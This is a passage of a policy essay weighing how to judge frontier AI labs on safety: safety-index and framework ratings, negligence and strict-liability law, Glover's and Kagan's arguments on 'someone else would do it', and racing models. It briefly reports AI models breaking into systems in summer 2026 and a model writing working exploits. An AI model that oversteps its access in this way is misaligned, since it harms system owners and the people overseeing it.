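Anthropic also came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025, with a score of 2.64. Over the following year it built Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits for them. A score that stays level is not very reassuring when the product has become so much more dangerous. But the institute has since added indicators and a panel member, so small differences between editions mean little. OpenAI's grade for existential safety changed more, rising from F to D+.

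Mistral, which came last on its first appearance, objected that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection is fair for any indicator that assumes the developer still controls the model. But losing that control is also part of what makes an open release risky.

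A bigger weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies on what companies publish or tell it, cannot verify their claims, and often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Four of the nine companies did not respond to its survey, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. That statement supports one side of the dispute the grades are supposed to inform. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions customers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

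### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only these documents, from twelve companies, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its document never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

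Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the lowest scorer, Cohere, 8%. The median was 18%. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's document commits it more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring released models, while broader ratings also count things like published research. A ranking therefore depends a good deal on what the rater counts.

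They also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if for each criterion it copied the best provision any of the twelve had already adopted. This comparison is more demanding than a ranking, because the rivals' conduct shows what is feasible and a company cannot excuse a gap by pointing out that its nearest competitor has one too.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they are willing to accept, so none had much to copy from the others. Outsiders cannot show that a company has exceeded its limit if it never stated one.

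The method gives marks for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so a company can score for a danger threshold that it has set too high to catch anything. It also doesn't check whether companies keep their word. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation after promising to share evaluation results. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. A critic could also call it unfair to hold a young industry to practices that aviation developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

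The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain. Their agreement that even the leading labs fall well short is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings would be.

### Tugs without radios

Courts were choosing between these yardsticks long before AI raters were. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs at fault.

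Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care but never defines it, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new and available device. He said some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Radios were cheap, they worked, and one line of tugs already supplied them.

A lab that defends itself by saying no competitor does more is making the tug owners' argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model under review helps people cause harm. By Hand's reasoning, that does not excuse any of them. A court would still have to ask what such trials cost and what harm they might prevent. When one company already takes a precaution, as G42 does by committing to annual outside audits, the others will find it harder to call it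 impractical.

The case is less helpful to someone who thinks the labs should not be building stronger models at all, because Hand's court considered what a tug should carry and did not consider whether coal should travel by sea. The tug owners could also have bought the device in question, whereas nobody sells a method for aligning superintelligence. Courts do not always follow Hand, either. They have traditionally judged doctors largely by what other doctors do, and if AI developers won similar treatment, industry custom would set the standard.

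### Dangerous even when done carefully

Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For a few activities, American law instead applies strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The classic example is blasting with explosives. A blaster who causes a neighbour's house to collapse has to pay for it, even if he was more careful than every other blaster.

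Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity belongs in this category. Judges weigh them together, and an activity need not satisfy all six. Two of the factors are a high degree of risk and the likelihood that any harm will be great. Frontier AI easily satisfies both if Evan Hubinger is right to put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. But if Gary Marcus is right that nobody has explained how that would happen, a court would have to rely on lesser dangers such as hacking.

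Another factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that care cannot eliminate the risk from such a system. Present models are a harder case, because some accidents look like ordinary carelessness. Care can prevent mistakes like the misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed for Claude's break-ins, which would give a court reason to apply negligence rather than strict liability.

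Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how one describes it. Using a chatbot is ordinary, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The commentary on section 520 draws a similar distinction between gas in household pipes, which is in common use, and large gas storage tanks, which are not. Whether the activity is inappropriate to its location matters a great deal for blasting but very little for software people can reach from anywhere. The last factor, the activity's value to the community compared with its danger, gives the labs their best argument, since their models already contribute to science and medicine. Applying it would also require a judge to settle most of the public debate about AI in one ruling.

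The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for treating the training and deployment of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. He expects negligence cases to focus on whether engineers left out a standard precaution, rather than whether anyone should have deployed the system while alignment was unsolved. Bryan Choi instead favors negligence in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), because it directs attention to the people who create and manage AI systems and to what they did.

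In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability for a chemical leak from a railway tank car, because ordinary care would have prevented it. He thought strict liability was useful mainly where care is not enough and people need a reason to consider moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Critics want frontier labs to consider these same options. If the critics are right that care cannot make the next generation of models safe, Posner's reasoning supports Weil's argument for strict liability.

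Strict liability, however, would make a lab pay for the harm it caused without showing that it had behaved badly. Someone who uses explosives may have to pay for damage to a neighbour's house even if the work was lawful, useful and done without fault. The rule also works only if someone survives to sue, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller accidents to reflect the larger catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

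### Best in class or excluded

Investors who want to avoid harmful companies have two main methods. Best-in-class investors buy the highest-rated companies in each industry, whatever the industry makes, while others exclude whole industries. Investors using different methods can agree on all the facts about a company and still reach opposite conclusions about it. For example, British American Tobacco spent years in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which select the leaders of each sector, but Norway's government pension fund excluded tobacco producers in 2010.

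Critics of the tobacco industry objected to the word "responsible" itself. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Tobacco Industry* (2004), Norbert Hirschhorn studied internal Philip Morris documents about how the company adopted a social responsibility programme, and asked whether selling tobacco could be compatible with social responsibility at all. Guido Palazzo and Ulf Richter argued in *CSR Business as Usual?* (2005) that the usual methods, such as charitable giving, cannot earn a cigarette maker the standing they earn other firms, because its product kills people who use it as intended. In 2008, countries in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted guidelines against treating the industry's "socially responsible" activities as normal.

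AI products differ from cigarettes in that most people who use Claude or ChatGPT come to no harm, and an investor who values those products has good reason to reward the company that makes them most carefully. The comparison fits better if the product is superintelligence and nobody knows how to build it safely. In that case, even the best-rated company would be unacceptable. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index made a milder version of the tobacco critics' complaint, objecting to companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

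### Saunders's principles

William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes eight principles that could serve as a fixed standard for companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly most things a human can. Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for systems smarter than their supervisors. He wrote the principles while wondering what he would have done as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and he wanted rules that would limit the damage if the person following them turned out to be wrong.

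One principle for decisions that might lead to disaster is that developers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can and, at a minimum, involve people with no conflict of interest. Another is that they should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders suggests that benefits might need to be ten times the harms, to allow for estimation errors, and thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. He ranks the possible evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes". He puts cases where developers have patched a system's dangerous behavior without understanding the cause near the bottom, because they cannot know how many similar faults remain.

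Four more apply to racing, which he defines as doing something otherwise bad for the world because it would be better for you to win than for someone else to. Developers should write down in advance when they would stop, keep accurate information about how close their rivals are, weigh the harm of a rival winning against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The remaining two are to withhold power from people nobody can hold accountable and to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles. He thinks the safest default then is to leave.

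A lab could meet most of these demands on its own. It could write down its stopping conditions without its rivals' agreement, and Saunders does not expect it to stop all work when those conditions are met. It could move its researchers from making models more intelligent to making existing ones more reliable. Anthropic has partly met the demand for disinterested judgement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve a decision to proceed if the case for it relies heavily on rivals posing greater risks. The Future of Life Institute could not tell whether the trust can veto other decisions.

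The demand for overwhelming evidence is much harder to meet. A lab might meet it for a modest update to a well-understood model, but nobody could meet it today for superintelligence. A company whose head of alignment science puts the risk above 10% exceeds Saunders's limit more than a hundredfold. A less honest developer could also abuse the tenfold margin by writing down figures that satisfy it, which a developer who is honest about uncertainty may never be able to do.

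Saunders himself applied the principles to OpenAI. The first draft of its safety framework did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be at the "Critical" level, which included the ability to cause millions of deaths. After he and several colleagues objected, OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders saw almost no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing. He later lost all trust in the company over exit agreements that threatened to take millions of dollars in equity from departing staff if they criticised it. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements. Its leadership can still override the advisers, although a board committee can reverse the decision.

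Two of the principles require a lab to study its rivals closely, because a rival's progress may change what a given action would achieve. But a rival's progress does not raise the amount of risk that Saunders will accept.

### What each yardstick costs

When labs are judged against each other, the whole field can get worse without any company losing its rank. All four leading American labs in the index have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases through competitor clauses, which make commitments depend on what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic loosened its pledge in February mainly on the grounds that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. It still ranked first in July, and its grade for safety frameworks had risen from C in summer 2025 to B-, although one reviewer said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across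 the board". The higher grade may be defensible, since the newer policy is more detailed and provides for outside reviews, but the grades alone don't show that the company withdrew a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

Defenders of the labs point out that a fixed standard gives no lab a reason to improve if every lab fails it. If the institute replaced its existential-safety grades with pass or fail and set the pass mark at B, Anthropic and xAI would both fail, however much more Anthropic had done. The standard can still be useful to people outside the labs. A legislator who learns that all nine companies fail has a reason to regulate the industry, and an investor has a reason not to invest in it.

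The Future of Life Institute hopes that its index will put pressure on labs by making their practices easy to compare. This seems to work on companies that care about their reputation. Meta published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, though the index may have had little influence, because legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the institute's survey.

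Some regulators have found a way to compare companies without lowering the standard. Under Japan's Top Runner programme for energy efficiency, the government bases a target on the most efficient product on the market, and all manufacturers must reach it by a later date. SaferAI's 51% could serve as a similar target for safety frameworks. Each company would have to adopt the best precautions any of them has shown to be possible, and the target would not fall if the leader later abandoned one.

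A target of this kind would still be based on what AI companies have managed so far, which may be far less than safety requires. Deciding whether a lab may build a system at all requires a limit on risk that does not depend on the industry's best effort. A lab that exceeds the limit and wants to keep building has to argue that stopping would not make the world safer.

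## The argument that someone less careful would build it anyway

Labs usually defend building stronger models by arguing that if they didn't build dangerous AI, someone less careful would. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made a short version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before the company existed. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

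The full argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this lab does.
2. The lab's presence speeds the field up only a little.
3. Its presence makes the outcome safer.
4. A lab may do what makes the outcome better.
5. So the lab may build powerful AI.

The first three premises are factual claims and the fourth is a moral one. The evidence for the factual premises comes from what rivals do when one lab slows down and what they copy from a careful lab. The argument also works only if the safety gained under premise 3 exceeds the safety lost to the extra speed in premise 2.

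Premise 1 supports less than it seems to, because claiming that AI is inevitable doesn't establish when it will arrive. The premise would be true even if rivals needed ten more years to build the same system without this lab, and alignment researchers could do a lot in ten years.

### From "may build" to "is responsible"

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the lab is permitted to build. An ambulance driver is permitted to go through a red light, but doing so at full speed without looking is irresponsible. A defender who wants to call the lab responsible has to add that it takes proper care and that it builds no more, and no faster, than the argument justifies. For example, a lab may need a model close to the best to influence its rivals, but that doesn't justify being a year ahead of them.

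The defender also has to justify the remaining risk, which is easy if "responsible" only means more careful than rivals. If it means keeping risk below a fixed limit, the defender must argue that a lab may exceed the limit when every alternative is worse. A critic can reject that claim while agreeing that the lab improves the outcome.

Finally, the lab has to keep checking whether the premises are true, because it profits from believing them. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023) lists reasons that could make building AGI more reasonable, including the fear that a less safety-focused lab or another country will build it first. It proposes that labs state publicly which reasons they rely on and what specific, verifiable observations would make them consider stopping. A later reviewer of the post thought that a responsible developer should not pause alone, but agreed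 that it should explain what it would do in different circumstances, and knew of no lab that had done so.

### The chemical weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that if he turns the job down someone else will take it. Glover thought this argument was very hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences. He also saw that it would excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody else is always willing to do those jobs.

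Another excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover thought this excuse usually fails. Sometimes the contribution only seems small because the problem is so large. A donation that saves one person does little to reduce a famine, but it still saves a life. In other cases each contribution really is tiny, and Glover gives an example. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm rather than none. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

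Premise 2 resembles the bandits' excuse. A lab that admits it speeds up the race a little also admits to a share of the harm, and even a small share of an enormous harm is large. Suppose the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is 20%. A lab that raises that chance to 20.2% adds 16 million expected deaths. Only a gain in safety under premise 3 could make up for that.

If the scientist is right about his replacement, however, his refusal changes nothing. Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute him, because an accurate description of his act includes the fact that an equally qualified person is waiting to take the job.

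Glover looked instead for effects that the scientist has ignored. One is that by taking the job he gives up other work, which would probably have been more useful than whatever the next candidate would choose to do instead. Another is that colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he accepts, and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing would let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job may also damage his character, because he would spend years on something he disapproves of.

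Glover conceded that an obscure scientist's refusal might affect hardly anyone, but one by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier lab's refusal would be closer to Russell's, since even a single researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew a huge audience by resigning. If a company known for its fear of AI keeps building it, investors and governments may conclude that the danger is tolerable. Defenders can answer that people listen to Anthropic only because it builds frontier models, so it would have had no audience if it had refused from the start.

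Glover thought the side effect people most often underestimate is the spiral, in which one person's act makes others more likely to do the same, and their acts influence more people. In a run on a currency, for example, each sale lowers confidence and so leads to more sales. It is hard to tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow, so anyone who cares about consequences has to consider it whenever one is possible.

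If each AI lab builds because the others are building, the race reinforces itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might one day create digital copies of human brains and mistreat them for competitive reasons. If every company acts on the excuse that others would do it anyway, together they create the competition each of them fears, and there would be much less of it if they all ignored the excuse.

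Glover accepted the excuse when side effects like these were too weak to change the result. He preferred this position to absolute prohibitions and to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, under which evil may come into the world, but not through me. Bernard Williams, who took up Glover's discussion in a later paper, was a critic of the utilitarian thinking behind premise 4. Glover added, half joking, that people who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, but the founders of frontier labs have generally made it openly.

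### A small chance of a large harm

In reply to "it makes no difference", Shelly Kagan explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that many acts that seem to change nothing have a small chance of changing a great deal. This reply does not depend on side effects. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens every time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but a customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore that the farm raises and kills one more.

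If the actions of n people together cause a harm B and a benefit g, each person should expect to cause a harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n. When B is greater than g, each should refrain, even though most of their individual actions would make no difference.

Kagan allows an exception for a customer who knows that their purchase won't trigger an order. If a reliable source tells the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, a 67th purchase cannot trigger one. A consequentialist can then object to the purchase only because of its influence on other people.

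A lab's excuse differs slightly from the customer's because the lab expects a rival to take its place. If another customer bought every chicken that the first one left on the shelf, the same number would be sold either way and the expected harm would be zero. But no lab knows that a rival would replace it so exactly. The rival might build the same system two years later, or run out of money and never build it. On Kagan's reasoning, even a 5% chance that nobody would build the system counts against the lab. The same reasoning can also help the lab. It doesn't have to prove that it will prevent a disaster, as long as its chance of preventing one is large enough to outweigh its chance of causing one.

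### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a careful lab and its two rivals are equally likely to build the system that determines whether there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab builds it and 20% if either rival does. If the careful lab leaves, one of the rivals builds the system and the risk is 20%. If it stays, the risk is the average of 10%, 20% and 20%, which is 16.7%.

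A third competitor may also make everyone hurry. If a is the extra risk from a faster race, as a proportion, the total risk when the lab stays is

16.7% × (1 + a)

If a is 10%, the total is 18.3% and staying is still better. If a is 20%, the total is 20% and staying is no better than leaving. If the careful lab also influences its rivals, so that their risk falls to 18% each, the total falls to 15.3%, and staying is better as long as a is below about 30%.

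The break-even point changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if the lab leaves | Risk if it stays, before any speed-up | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 16.7% | 20% |
| The lab cuts its rivals' risk to 18% by staying | 20% | 15.3% | 30% |
| There is a 5% chance that nobody builds the system if the lab leaves | 19% | 16.7% | 14% |
| Its staff could cut the rivals' risk to 18% from outside | 18% | 16.7% | 8% |
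| The lab's own risk is really 18% | 20% | 19.3% | 3% |
| The lab's own risk is really 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Some people doubt that speed does much harm. As part of the case it opposes, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that progress in alignment may come mostly from progress in frontier AI. If that is right, a could be close to zero.

But even without any speed-up, the risk in the original example is one in six if the careful lab stays. If the catastrophe killed everyone, staying would reduce expected deaths by about 270 million, from 1.6 billion to 1.33 billion, but the remaining risk would be more than 160 times Saunders's limit of 1 in 1,000. The careful lab itself would have a 1 in 30 chance of causing the catastrophe.

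The careful lab could improve these figures by becoming more likely to build the decisive system. If it had an even chance, the risk before any speed-up would be 15%. But it would probably have to build faster to get that chance, which would increase a.

### Every lab can believe it is the careful one

OpenAI began with distrust of Google. Musk testified in April 2026 that he had found Google's co-founder Larry Page not "sufficiently caring about AI safety" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He had wanted an open-source nonprofit as a counterpoint to Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Altman testified that the founders believed no one person should be in charge of AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026,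 *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The other founders soon had the same worry about Musk. They asked him what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, and he said he might pass it on to his children.

The emails also show how quickly the new lab began to race. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February Musk was telling Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

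Anthropic began with distrust of OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he no longer believed its leaders were sincere. Business Today (2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people whom they don't trust and whose vision they don't share. According to a Wall Street Journal account in To Vima (2026), the founders also left because of disputes over power and credit, including a fight about whether Brockman could work on language models. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies such as OpenAI with "public-good" companies that would do safety research. He thought the ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market.

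Musk founded xAI in 2023, partly to correct what he saw as misalignment at OpenAI and Google. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails* that Musk had held back until then because he feared doing more harm than good, but later called his early view of the danger "naïve". The AI Safety Index now ranks xAI well below both OpenAI and Google.

Even if the founders were all sincere, they can't all have been right. If each of three labs believes that its own risk is 10% and the others' is 20%, at most one of them is correct. Suppose that the risk is really 20% at all three and that a, the proportion by which a lab raises the total risk by staying, is 15%. Each lab calculates that staying lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.2%, but staying actually raises it to 23%.

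Glover's scientist fills a vacancy, so one person does the work whether or not he takes the job. OpenAI, however, became a competitor to Google without replacing it, and Anthropic and xAI later did the same with OpenAI. Musk said in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he hoped to slow (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He competes with both companies, but he was also criticising the results of his own decision.

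A lab that thinks it is the careful one has an extra reason to hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy AGI. The winner takes everything, but if its system is misaligned, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Each player faces this possible catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the size of the catastrophe deters neither from going first.

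The result is worse if one player believes that its own system is safer. Its gain from leading rather than following is then

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

where V is the value of the AGI, I is the cost of investing in it, D is the cost of a catastrophe, and each π is the probability that a player's system is safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose that I is 20 and the lab thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. Without the premium, the lab would deploy once AGI was worth more than 22.2. If D is 100, the premium is 10 and the threshold falls to 11.1. If D is 200, the lab would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. In this model, the lab that most fears a catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason to deploy first, which makes it harder to believe that a careful lab adds only a little speed.

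Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy if the lab does not, so it can't show that a race is inevitable. But a lab that argues someone less careful would build it anyway makes the same assumption.

Optimists are also more likely to found labs. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, when several actors can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious one determines the outcome. If ten groups consider starting a careful lab and some overestimate how safe they would be, those are the groups most likely to go ahead.

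Anthropic claims less than some of its critics suggest. It told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never said "only Anthropic" can build safe AI. Premise 3 can hold even if other labs are safe too, but it still needs evidence that the lab makes the outcome safer than it would be without the lab.

### What would show that a lab is safer

Good intentions are weak evidence, partly because outsiders can't easily verify them. OpenAI's lawyers said that safety was not a priority for Musk and that he called employees who worked on it "jackasses". The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk, asked if he had ever called an employee that, said it was possible.

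A lab's founding structure doesn't guarantee much either, because it may not last. OpenAI was meant to differ from Google by being open and nonprofit. Within a month of the launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Elon Musk replied "Yup". In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

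Better evidence would compare labs on the danger in question. The AI Safety Index gives some support for the claim that Anthropic is safer than xAI. But it gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade on existential safety, so it doesn't support the claim that Anthropic's systems would be half as risky as OpenAI's. Strict filters against biological weapons don't support that claim either if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. In that case, better safety practices might only reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, and a speed-up that raised the overall risk by 3% would cancel the benefit.

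The argument also requires the lab to be safer than the competitor that would actually replace it, which may not be the least careful one. If Anthropic's departure would mostly help Google DeepMind, showing that Anthropic is safer than xAI does little to support the argument.

The lab also has to stay safer than its rivals as the pressure grows. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could push even responsible developers to cut corners. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is some evidence that a lab can resist this pressure, although Anthropic gave up only part of a lead and stayed at the frontier.

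Since every lab benefits from being judged more careful than its rivals, someone outside the lab should make that judgment. Musk has suggested giving leading labs a week or two to test each other's models before release, because rivals would keep each other honest. Such tests couldn't show how a future superintelligence would behave, but they would be better evidence than a founder's opinion of rival labs.

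A lab without such evidence has no good reason to assume that its systems would be less dangerous than its rivals'. If they are equally dangerous, the lab can make the outcome safer only by making its rivals more careful.

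## What happens if one careful lab stops

Defenders of the frontier labs often say that if a careful lab stopped, its rivals would build the same systems nearly as quickly, and the field would have one fewer careful developer. No frontier lab has tried stopping, so the evidence is indirect: an economic model, an experiment in which volunteers simulated a race, and measurements of how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders.

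A lab could stop training stronger models without closing. It could keep selling the models it has and studying how to make them safe. People who talk about unilateral restraint usually mean this kind of stop. Closing down would be more drastic, because the lab's staff, chips and investors would then be free to go to its rivals.

### Three labs and a shared danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers three identical labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab always uses 5% of it for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between serving customers and making models more capable.

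Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and one year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down reaches each stage knowing more, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes everyone safer.

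The labs still have reasons to hurry. They prefer to profit sooner, and arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third when all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, but each lab considers only its own loss when choosing its speed.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the hurdle is

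N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The unit is cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H).

With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle for a racing lab is 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825. If a common rule set one speed for all three, they would arrive together and one of them would win the prize however slowly they went, so the hurdle would be only r, or 0.0025. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three would if they decided together.

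| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% and two race | 35% at the two rivals | about 20 months at the two rivals | 57% |

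Gan starts from the first row and fits the rest of the model to it. The other rows are results. A common rule has to bind all three labs and limit their speed, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

In the model, if one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

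Most of that improvement comes from the lab's own restraint. A catastrophe can begin at any of the three labs, and each accounts for a third of the danger. If the rivals ignored the lab's restraint and stayed at 50%, the risk would still be about 61% under Gan's equations. The rivals' reaction accounts for only four percentage points of the improvement, because it delays them by two months.

Defenders are right that the lab would give up its position if it stopped. By Gan's formula for the prize, its chance of winning would fall from one in three to about one in eighty. But there would also be one fewer place where a catastrophe could start.

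In the earlier worked example, a single decisive system determined everyone's fate, whereas in Gan's model the danger adds up across labs. Which is more accurate depends on the kind of disaster. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit Gan's model, because OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude models caused separate accidents, and neither company could have prevented the other's by being careful. The worked example fits better if the first superintelligence takes control of everything or protects everyone from later ones, because that one system is then decisive and it matters a great deal who builds it.

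Gan also assumes that the labs are equally careful, which the defenders of a careful lab would dispute. If one lab were half as dangerous as each of its rivals and the starting risk were still 75%, the risk would fall to about 67% if that lab stopped and the others did not react, compared with 61% if the labs were equally careful. Stopping would still help because a careful lab in this model has no way to make its rivals safer.

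Staying might be better if the lab could influence its rivals. Gan calculates that if all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, the risk would fall to 54%, even though they would offset some of the extra safety by racing harder. A lab whose example persuaded both rivals to do this would achieve slightly more than by stopping alone, but it would have to persuade them to quintuple their safety effort.

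When one lab in a three-lab race holds back, its rivals may speed up or slow down. The two are left in a close contest, where a small head start shifts the odds more than it did before, and that encourages them to speed up. But each also expects to win more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and the fear of that loss is stronger when the prize is large. Gan finds that, for small amounts of restraint, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if it is worth less.

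Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027". If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize, because they discount the future and ignore each other's losses. So if the danger is moderate, prizes are likely to matter less than Gan's main results suggest.

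The model also leaves out foreign rivals. The 6% applies only if no developer outside the rule keeps racing, so it is probably too optimistic for a rule that binds only American labs. Labs in the model don't consider customer revenue either, which makes restraint look cheaper than it would be for a company with large computing contracts to pay for.

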